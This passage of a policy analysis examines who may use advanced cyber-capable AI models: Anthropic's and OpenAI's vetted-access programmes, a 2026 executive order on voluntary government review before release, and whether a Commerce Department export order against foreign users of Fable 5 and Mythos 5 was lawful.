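Suppose a hospital's security team, a researcher at a foreign university and a cloud reseller each ask Anthropic for a model with fewer safeguards.

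The hospital has the easiest case. An administrator submits one application that gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number and describes the team's work. The hospital must also confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require stronger authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. With Defense Access, the team can use Mythos 5.2 to investigate an intrusion or check whether a flaw is real.

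The team needs Red Team Access to attack the hospital's own network as a test. It must show that the hospital has an established security programme, that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and that the testers are qualified. If the hospital hires outside testers, their firm must apply instead. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says reviews are taking longer. In the meantime, the hospital can use Defense Access if it qualifies.

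The researcher can apply alone for Defense Access with a passport and, if asked, a live selfie. The programme's published rules contain no nationality test, whereas the June order would have excluded this person whatever the research was about. But developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. The university could apply, but Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams, and an academic laboratory fits none of these categories well. Conference talks count as proof of skill, but the laboratory may have no security programme to document. At OpenAI, the researcher would need a hardware security key and might live in a region where OpenAI does not offer Daybreak.

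Resellers fare worst because they want access for people Anthropic has not vetted. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which only the reseller's staff use the model and customers receive finished work. It also accepts defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt a model with reduced safeguards, which is what resellers normally sell. Each customer has to apply to Anthropic and link its cloud account. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flagged traffic that Anthropic requires, so only customers with an exemption from data retention can take part there. OpenAI also bans resale and sends firms that serve customers to a separate partner programme.

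The outcomes for the hospital and the reseller match the risk fairly well. In both cases Anthropic asks who will control the model and what they will do with it, which is more relevant than nationality. The researcher's case is less satisfactory, because the rules fit the security industry better than they fit universities. Kembery and colleagues warned that restricting access too tightly could delay safety research.

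### Refusal without appeal

Critics object that the company that writes the criteria for these private lists also judges the applications and handles the complaints, and may have commercial reasons to favour some applicants. Singh warns in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’* that an exclusive consortium of this kind could break competition law, and argues for regulatory oversight.

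The complaint about unpublished criteria is weaker than it used to be, because Anthropic now lists the certificates, registry entries and test reports it accepts for Red Team Access. It still applies to Glasswing. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it was adding in June. OpenAI has named some of its participants, but one factor it weighs is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could justify almost any decision. These programmes' published rules also lack the evidence Kembery and Reed asked for on how much risk each kind of user adds.

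The complaint about appeals remains strong. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, said the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form. The October version drops the appeals section and says applicants can reapply after seven days. Reapplying does little for applicants whose evidence the reviewer misjudged, though it helps those who have found better evidence. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

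At OpenAI, support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success* once ruled out retries too, though the company now allows some. After correcting a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual users, apologised, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of success. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user describes losing access on 19 August and then seeing a message that the account was unverified or ineligible. OpenAI may have been right about that account, but the user could not tell from the message which of the two problems applied.

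Developers can reply that refusal harms applicants less than it may seem. Rejected applicants can still use the ordinary models, which Anthropic says are enough for reviewing code and fixing known problems. Customers on its enterprise plan can also have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through Claude Security without joining the programme. Access has widened quickly. Anthropic went from about 50 chosen partners in April to open applications for Mythos in October, which does not look like an attempt to keep the model exclusive. Developers probably have a good reason to keep some checks secret, since impostors could use full explanations of refusals to learn how to pass.

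This reply justifies some secrecy about the checks, but it does not explain why the same company should make the final decision about its own mistakes. A developer could let someone outside the original review hear appeals in confidence and still control its criteria. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, but this means applicants must satisfy a second body to which they cannot appeal.

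## The case for voluntary government review before release

A government can also review a model before release if the developer agrees. The developer gets a second opinion and still makes the final decision. President Trump chose this approach on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to work out how such reviews would run.

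### From a classified test to trusted partners

The order sets out four steps:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides what makes a model a "covered frontier model". The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".
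3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Only the last two steps need the developer's consent. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA would apply a test that developers could neither see nor contest. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label", he wrote, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The order attaches no duties to the label. The NSA could hardly test an unreleased model that its developer had not shared, so a developer that declined the program would probably get the label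 only after launch.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports usually describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else does, so a developer could follow it exactly and still release the model to the public months after first showing it to the government.

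The clause on licensing is also narrow. It only prevents officials from using the section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Other parts of the order preserve every department's existing legal powers and give nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic under export rules ten days later without contradicting the order, and Anthropic could not have relied on the clause to stop it.

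### What officials finished in August

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials briefed a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

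What outsiders know therefore comes mostly from unnamed people familiar with the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives one of the fullest accounts, which compares with the order as follows:

| | Executive order | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
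| Who is involved? | The NSA director makes the determination | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Which version? | Models under development | A version as close to public release as possible |
| What protects the model? | Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Organisations that the developer and government select together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

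The limit to closed models is the largest change, because the order refers to AI models in general. The limit leaves out open-weight models, for which review before release matters more because nobody can recall them once they are released. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Nolan found two opposite expectations for American developers of open models. They might catch up faster because they face fewer obstacles, or they might lose customers to closed models that look "government-approved".

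Nolan read the limit on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff, who often use a new model in their work before its release. If that is right, a developer that volunteers also gives up some use of its best model for up to a month.

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access under unpublished criteria, but gave no source for the number (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy 2026). In June, Lutnick cleared a similar number of American institutions to use Mythos 5, so the figure may refer to that list rather than to partners chosen under the framework.

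Little public evidence shows how the reviews have worked since. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in mid-August that officials were still writing the testing standards and deciding each agency's role. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. Officials had already told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

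Developers have released several advanced models since August, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the framework has evidently not stopped releases. But without published results, it is hard to say which models went through a full review or whether the review made any of them safer.

### Why supporters prefer it to a licence

Supporters first argue that the review is quick. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony because he feared it would weaken the American lead over China. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found that the shorter period was the only substantive change in the version he signed. David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. His claim is plausible if the review runs alongside the developer's own final tests.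 Asking for nearly finished models also lets officials test something close to what the public will get, although it leaves less time to fix any faults they find.

The second argument is that developers and the government each have knowledge the other needs. Developers know their models, and the NSA knows a good deal about how foreign states attack computer networks. CAISI has tested models under voluntary agreements since the Biden administration, and Davis Wright Tremaine expected it to play a meaningful role in the new reviews. Government experts also need developers' cooperation to keep up. Defense One (2026) reported in June that, according to an official, the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

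Shared expertise has limits, though. Government testing before launch did not prevent Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. A benchmark of hacking ability might not have helped, since it does not measure how well a model's safeguards hold. Officials with 30 days of access could test both hacking ability and safeguards, but the order requires a benchmark only for hacking ability.

Supporters can also point out that the scheme needs no new agency, licence or act of Congress. A company can stay out of it without breaking the law, and officials can change the tests as models improve. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the classified benchmarks and the review window as "significant institutional architecture". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes a drawback, which is that the order relies on existing budgets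 and leaves it unclear which organisations should do the technical work or with what resources.

The last argument is that both sides can keep sensitive information secret. Developers share valuable models under confidentiality rules, and the government doesn't reveal how it measures hacking ability. If it published the exact tests, a developer might train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most.

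This is a good argument for classifying the benchmark, but a weaker one for withholding the whole framework. The order makes only the benchmarking secret. Asked about the framework, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which expresses a preference more than a security reason. De Mooy, who accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, cites US export rules as a precedent. For decades, these rules have published thresholds such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

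Secrecy also favours the companies that were briefed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies without a briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to join. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

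### Three requests without legal force

The government has also influenced access through informal requests, two of which it made before the framework existed. These requests are the best available evidence of how free developers are to refuse.

In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that could use Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites concerns about security and computing capacity. Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint" and reports that the company said it was discussing additional partners with the government.

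ORF Middle East, a think tank, concluded that access to such models now depended on government approval. The outcome was less one-sided, because the administration later approved 111 additional organisations, more than Anthropic had originally proposed. But Anthropic waited for that approval although no published rule required it, and it later cut off the South Korean telecoms company under threat of export controls.

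The request to limit GPT-5.6 in June had a more visible effect. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. But according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 companies. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

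OpenAI's own results gave some support to this concern. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. It also reported that the model could not produce a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself, and that it remained below the company's own "critical" level for cyber risk. There was no agreed threshold in June, so neither side could show that the model was above or below it.

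OpenAI left it unclear in public whether officials could reject a partner, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). The memo is probably the better evidence, since Altman had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role to staff.

CAISI then tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When the press reported that the administration had given a green light, a White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That fairly describes the order's terms, but it is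 harder to reconcile with Altman's memo or with OpenAI's decision to accept limits it openly disliked.

The third request reportedly concerned research rather than a model release. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays that account, which relies on unnamed sources, and links the request to fears that AI could soon break widely used encryption. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings.

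The NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If it did make the request, it went beyond the executive order, whose section on frontier models covers testing and early access, not what a company may study. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". There may well be a good case for limiting research that could expose the world's encrypted data, but when the request is private, outsiders cannot judge whether the limit is too broad or when it should end.

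### Gaps in a scheme that companies may leave

In July, the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

The largest American developers have so far engaged with voluntary review. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google were already doing. By August Meta was at the briefing. There is still a gap in the framework's criteria, which reportedly exclude every open model.

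One reason companies take part is that they want to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios. De Mooy suspects they have calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying, and the June suspension of Anthropic's models supports this. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how that suspension affects companies' compliance, and whether to require some testing before release. The threat of another order probably leads developers to submit more models for review, but it also makes their participation weak evidence that they accept the terms.

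## The case for immediate government orders, and whether export law allows them

The threat of an order persuades developers only if the government can carry it out quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, made the threat fairly openly in July. According to S&P Global, he told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they avoid voluntary review. There is a good case for giving a government such a tool, but it is much less clear that export law already provided one in June.

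### Why a government might not wait

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch, and anyone can copy a published jailbreak. Rulemaking is far slower. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would scrap a rule on AI chips and models, but it took eighteen months to publish the formal repeal, in November 2026, even though it had already stopped enforcing the rule. At that pace, the department could not write a new rule in time to stop a dangerous model.

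Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, summarized the case for acting early as "you can't un-export a capability". He described two tests that a government might use. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. Under a capability test, they ask only whether the model has the dangerous ability. The incremental test is fairer to the developer, but it requires up-to-date knowledge of every rival model, which Hoefer doubted the agencies had. The capability test is quicker to apply, but it could justify suspending almost any frontier model, because nearly all of them have some ability that officials could call sensitive.

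The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless thought the government's case was persuasive. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), Loveless called a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice because officials stop the transfer first and "adjudicate the technical merits later".

The government may also have evidence that it cannot publish. If American intelligence agencies had seen a China-linked group using Mythos, as officials reportedly suspected, the group could have learned from a public account how to avoid detection. That would explain why the public got no reasons, but not why Anthropic, by its own account, received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, since officials can show documents to a few people in confidence.

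Finally, a government can reverse a suspension, whereas nobody can undo the theft of a hospital's patient records. Lutnick withdrew the June order after eighteen days, and Fable 5 was back the next day. But some of the harm from a suspension is permanent too. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A defender who loses a tool for three weeks may also leave a flaw unfixed long enough for an attacker to find it, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

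The argument from reversibility is strongest in the first few days, when officials know least and the suspension has done little harm. It weakens every week, as officials have more time to check their evidence and the harm grows. Lutnick's letter had no expiry date. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the requirement would last until the bureau sent another letter, and nothing obliged the bureau to send one.

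Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a transparent process based on technical facts. The Commerce Department instead used a 2018 statute that Congress had written mainly with other technologies in mind.

### What Lutnick's letter relied on

Kessler's bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Many of its controls apply to items on a public list. BIS can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company, usually in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular item or customer. The requirement applies at once.

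Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. The letters usually concern specific customers in China, and a broader public rule often follows. Lutnick sent Anthropic the same kind of letter but applied it to every foreign person in the world, which Just Security called unprecedented. He warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

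One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was 50 U.S.C. 4817, which covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In FindLaw's copy, the provision directs the Commerce Secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary may use interim controls, such as telling someone that an export now needs a licence, which is almost exactly what an is-informed letter does.

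The difficulty is the word "identified", because subsection (a) requires a process for identifying technologies that includes a period for public comment. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department had completed that process for any category that includes Anthropic's models, and it is very unlikely to have done so for the models themselves in the three days after their launch. The department could reply that interim controls would be pointless if they had to wait for public comments. That is a sensible reading of what Congress wanted, but the text seems to apply interim controls to technologies that have already been through the process. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, so there is no earlier practice to go by.

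The other ground was a rule on military intelligence, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in January 2021. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (BIS, 2025) sets out the general prohibition, which applies when an exporter knows that an item is meant for military intelligence in one of several named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick relied on paragraph (b), which allows BIS to demand a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" of such use or of diversion to it. Under that paragraph, he did not have to show that Anthropic knew of any military-intelligence customer in those countries.

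He did need a risk connected with military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the most detailed legal analysis of the order, called it odd that a rule about a defined set of countries would support an order against all foreigners, and noted that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The government's best answer is that anyone's access can be diverted. A Chinese intelligence officer could use an account opened by a company in Singapore, and Anthropic had no quick way to find out. A licence requirement for the named countries alone would therefore have stopped only careless users. This is a fair argument for covering strangers in other countries, but a poor one for covering Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom the company knows and can supervise.

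The emerging-technology provision extends beyond military intelligence, but it requires the technology to have been identified beforehand. The military-intelligence rule has no such requirement, but it applies only where there is a particular kind of risk. Both cover only exports, re-exports and transfers, so the order's legality depends on whether Anthropic exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it.

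### The weights as a controlled item

Rozenshtein considered the model's weights the clearest fit for export law, and Harvard Law Review agreed that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. The military-intelligence rule covers any item subject to the export regulations, so the weights did not need to be on BIS's control list.

Some weights were on the list. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review treated it as gone. But *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO,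 the congressional watchdog, shows that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026. The Commerce Department had told its staff not to enforce it but had not yet repealed it.

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the regulations still required a licence for model weights, but he apparently did not invoke that requirement. Doing so would have been awkward, since his department had called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It would also have achieved little, because the weights of Fable 5 stayed on providers' servers, and a control on weights would have affected the employees and companies that handle them but not the subscribers.

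### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

The letter covered two kinds of transaction. One was sending or taking the models out of the United States, or from one foreign country to another. A cloud company that copies the weights to a data centre in Frankfurt is exporting them in the ordinary sense. But if someone in Toronto types a question and a server in Virginia answers it, the weights do not move.

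The other theory was the deemed export. Under section 734.13(b), releasing "technology" or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule fits well for a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who works directly with the weights, but it fits a Canadian subscriber there only if using the model amounts to a release. Lutnick kept to this theory until the end. His letter of 30 June, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), still listed deemed exports among the transactions that would no longer need a licence.

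BIS's past guidance is the main obstacle to treating use of a model as a release. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert, traces this guidance to January 2009, when BIS advised that renting out computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, a position it confirmed in 2014. In several other opinions, BIS found no export when a company hosted software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A subscription to Fable 5 closely fits this description.

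The Harvard Law Review essay also cites a 2016 Bureau of Industry and Security rule that distinguished revealing a technology from giving "theoretical or potential access" to it. A user who sends a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. If answering a prompt is not a release, the essay concludes, the Commerce Department had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the United States.

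The government's best reply is that an adversary may not need a model's weights if it can copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this danger, since it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models this way.

A Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, but computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. An expert can reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, yet section 734.13(a)(2) excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a controlled release.

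Distilling a model is similar to reconstructing a program's source code, but reconstruction recovers a version of the original program, while distillation produces a different model that imitates the original. Distillation therefore looks even less like a release of the original. The imitation may still be all an adversary wants, and it could be much more dangerous than a reconstructed program such as a word processor. That would matter a great deal if the law controlled capabilities, but the deemed-export rule controls releases of technology and source code. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so the risk of distillation would justify limits on volume, or a ban on particular laboratories, more readily than a ban on a foreign student who asks ten questions a day.

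The government also faces a problem with section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts widely disseminated software. Harvard Law Review calls this exemption a plausible defence for Anthropic. If using a model counts as receiving it, a model on sale to the general public resembles published software, even though Anthropic has never published Fable 5's weights; if it doesn't, there was no release to control. The government would probably answer that a paid service with usage rules is not publication. That answer seems right for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

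### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggested that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" for, among other things, the "development" or "use" of controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer from Fable 5 that explained to a foreign user how to build such software might meet that definition. This argument avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer, even if the user doesn't receive the model.

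This is probably the most promising theory for a future order, but it fits the June order badly. As Harvard Law Review points out, Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not mention their answers or any controlled item they would help someone build. The letter also applied before anyone had asked the models a question. A ban on all use in case some answers are dangerous again looks like a control on potential access.

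Rozenshtein saw that the government would have to defend such a ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The order's legality would then depend partly on whether they could, a technical question the two sides disputed. A narrower order could have required a licence only for answers that contain controlled information, and left Anthropic to block those answers. The settlement came close to this in practice, since Anthropic added a classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report and the Commerce Department dropped its controls.

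### Other powers the government might have used

When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the military-intelligence rule in 2021, it also restricted what "U.S. persons" may do to support certain military-intelligence users, according to its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). A control on support seems better suited to an online service than a control on exports, because it can apply even when nothing crosses a border. But the government would still need to connect Anthropic's service to a military-intelligence user, which would be hard for hundreds of millions of people at once.

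The Harvard Law Review essay also considers economic sanctions, which the Treasury administers under a different statute. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so there is precedent for controlling remote use. However, the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The essay finds Executive Order 13873, a 2019 emergency order on foreign threats to American information technology, a poor fit because it was designed for imports. It concludes that no single regime clearly supports what the Commerce Department did.

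The order's legal basis was strong for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights and for copies of the weights sent abroad, but weak for the people it affected most, the foreign customers using the models over the internet. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", which seems fair for the order as a whole, but he too thought it far from clear that remote use counts as an export.

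### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a small American company based in San Jose, sued the federal government in Washington, DC. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement in the meantime. The company sells lawyers drafting and case-management tools built on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada.

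Legion argued that remote use of a model is not a release under the 2018 statute or the deemed-export rule, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. It called the harm to its business "existential". The Next Web quotes its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact", which directly answers the claim that suspensions are reversible.

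Legion dropped the case once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had raised the question of whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court appears to have ruled on the June order, or on whether using a hosted AI model is an export.

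The next order could easily escape a ruling in the same way. Anthropic did not join Legion's suit, and while the case was pending, the company thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. A developer that wants its model back within weeks has good reason to negotiate rather than sue. Customers may still sue, but their reason for suing disappears when the model returns.

Congress asked some of the same questions. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked for:

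- every legal authority behind the order;
- the factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use;
- an explanation of whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies, and if not, why it could bypass that process;
- an account of whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether officials had tested them all to the same standard.

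They asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary. In July, Kessler gave part of the answer by testifying that other departments did not have to review the order. That may well be true of is-informed letters in general, but the emerging-technology provision, which Lutnick chose to cite, may still have its own requirements.

### Two measures written for remote use

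Congress and the Commerce Department have each worked on rules that expressly cover remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, five months before the order to Anthropic. The bill would add "remote access" to the exports, re-exports and transfers that the 2018 statute already covers. The *Remote Access Security Act* defines the term as access by a foreign person, through the internet or another network, to an item located elsewhere. For access to qualify, the Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

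The definition fits a hosted model well because it does not require a release and depends on the user's distance from the item rather than on a national border. It would apparently cover a foreign subscriber in Chicago as well as one in Toronto. The Secretary would have to keep congressional committees informed of planned regulations and their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

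The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it there in August. A companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025 went to the same committee.

Rozenshtein took the House's vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, since the House would otherwise have had no need to act. The vote is reasonable but not conclusive evidence. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency arguably already has, and one chamber's vote does not change the meaning of a 2018 statute.

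The Commerce Department's rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in third countries, where the chips could lawfully go, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had allowed this under its old view of cloud computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, servers and related items if the seller knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

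The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power, and applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Existing data centres above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days to keep serving these customers. The rule also covers changes of use, so a buyer cannot install the chips for permitted customers and then rent them to a Chinese company.

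| | Remote Access Security Act | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed the House; in a Senate committee when last listed | In force; public comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| What needs a licence | Remote access itself, if the Commerce Department chooses to require one | Supplying advanced chips and related items to certain data centres |
| Whose use matters | Any foreign person's | Companies based in, or owned from, Macau or arms-embargoed countries |
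| Minimum amount of use | None, but the Secretary must find a serious risk | 12 million units of processing performance |
| Use of a hosted AI model | Probably covered | Not controlled as such |

The rule therefore does not control who may use Fable 5. It would not cover Legion's Canadian developers or a foreign student in the United States. A possible borderline case is a foreign data centre that runs an American model for one Chinese-owned customer on such a scale that it arguably provides the computing power "for" that customer. Even then, the licence would concern the chips in the data centre, not access to the model.

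BIS also avoided the argument over release by attaching conditions to the sale of a physical product, which is plainly an export, and making later remote use a reason to require a licence. Wiley found that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but doesn't entirely overturn it. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. To suspend another hosted model, the Commerce Department will have to rely on the same disputed reading of "export" as it did in June, unless the Senate passes the House's bill.

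## The case for access rules set by statute

A statute could settle in advance whether the government may stop a hosted model, on what evidence, and for how long. Anthropic and the Commerce Department argued about these questions in June. The executive branch already limits some releases without such a statute. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that the clearance of GPT-5.6 in July formalized government approval of frontier models. If officials are going to approve releases in practice, Congress has a good reason to set the rules for doing so in law.

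Equal treatment is another reason to set access rules by statute. In June, Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI a request, although officials thought the two companies' models had similar hacking abilities. No published rule explained the difference, though it may have been justified, since Fable 5 was already on sale and Amazon had got past its safeguards. A law that covers every developer above a stated threshold makes uneven treatment easier to spot and gives a developer something to cite in court.

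A statute would also put the government in a stronger legal position. The June order was weakest on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, and a law about AI models would not need to treat it as one.

### Five questions for the law to answer

In August, De Mooy proposed five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about government review of AI models:

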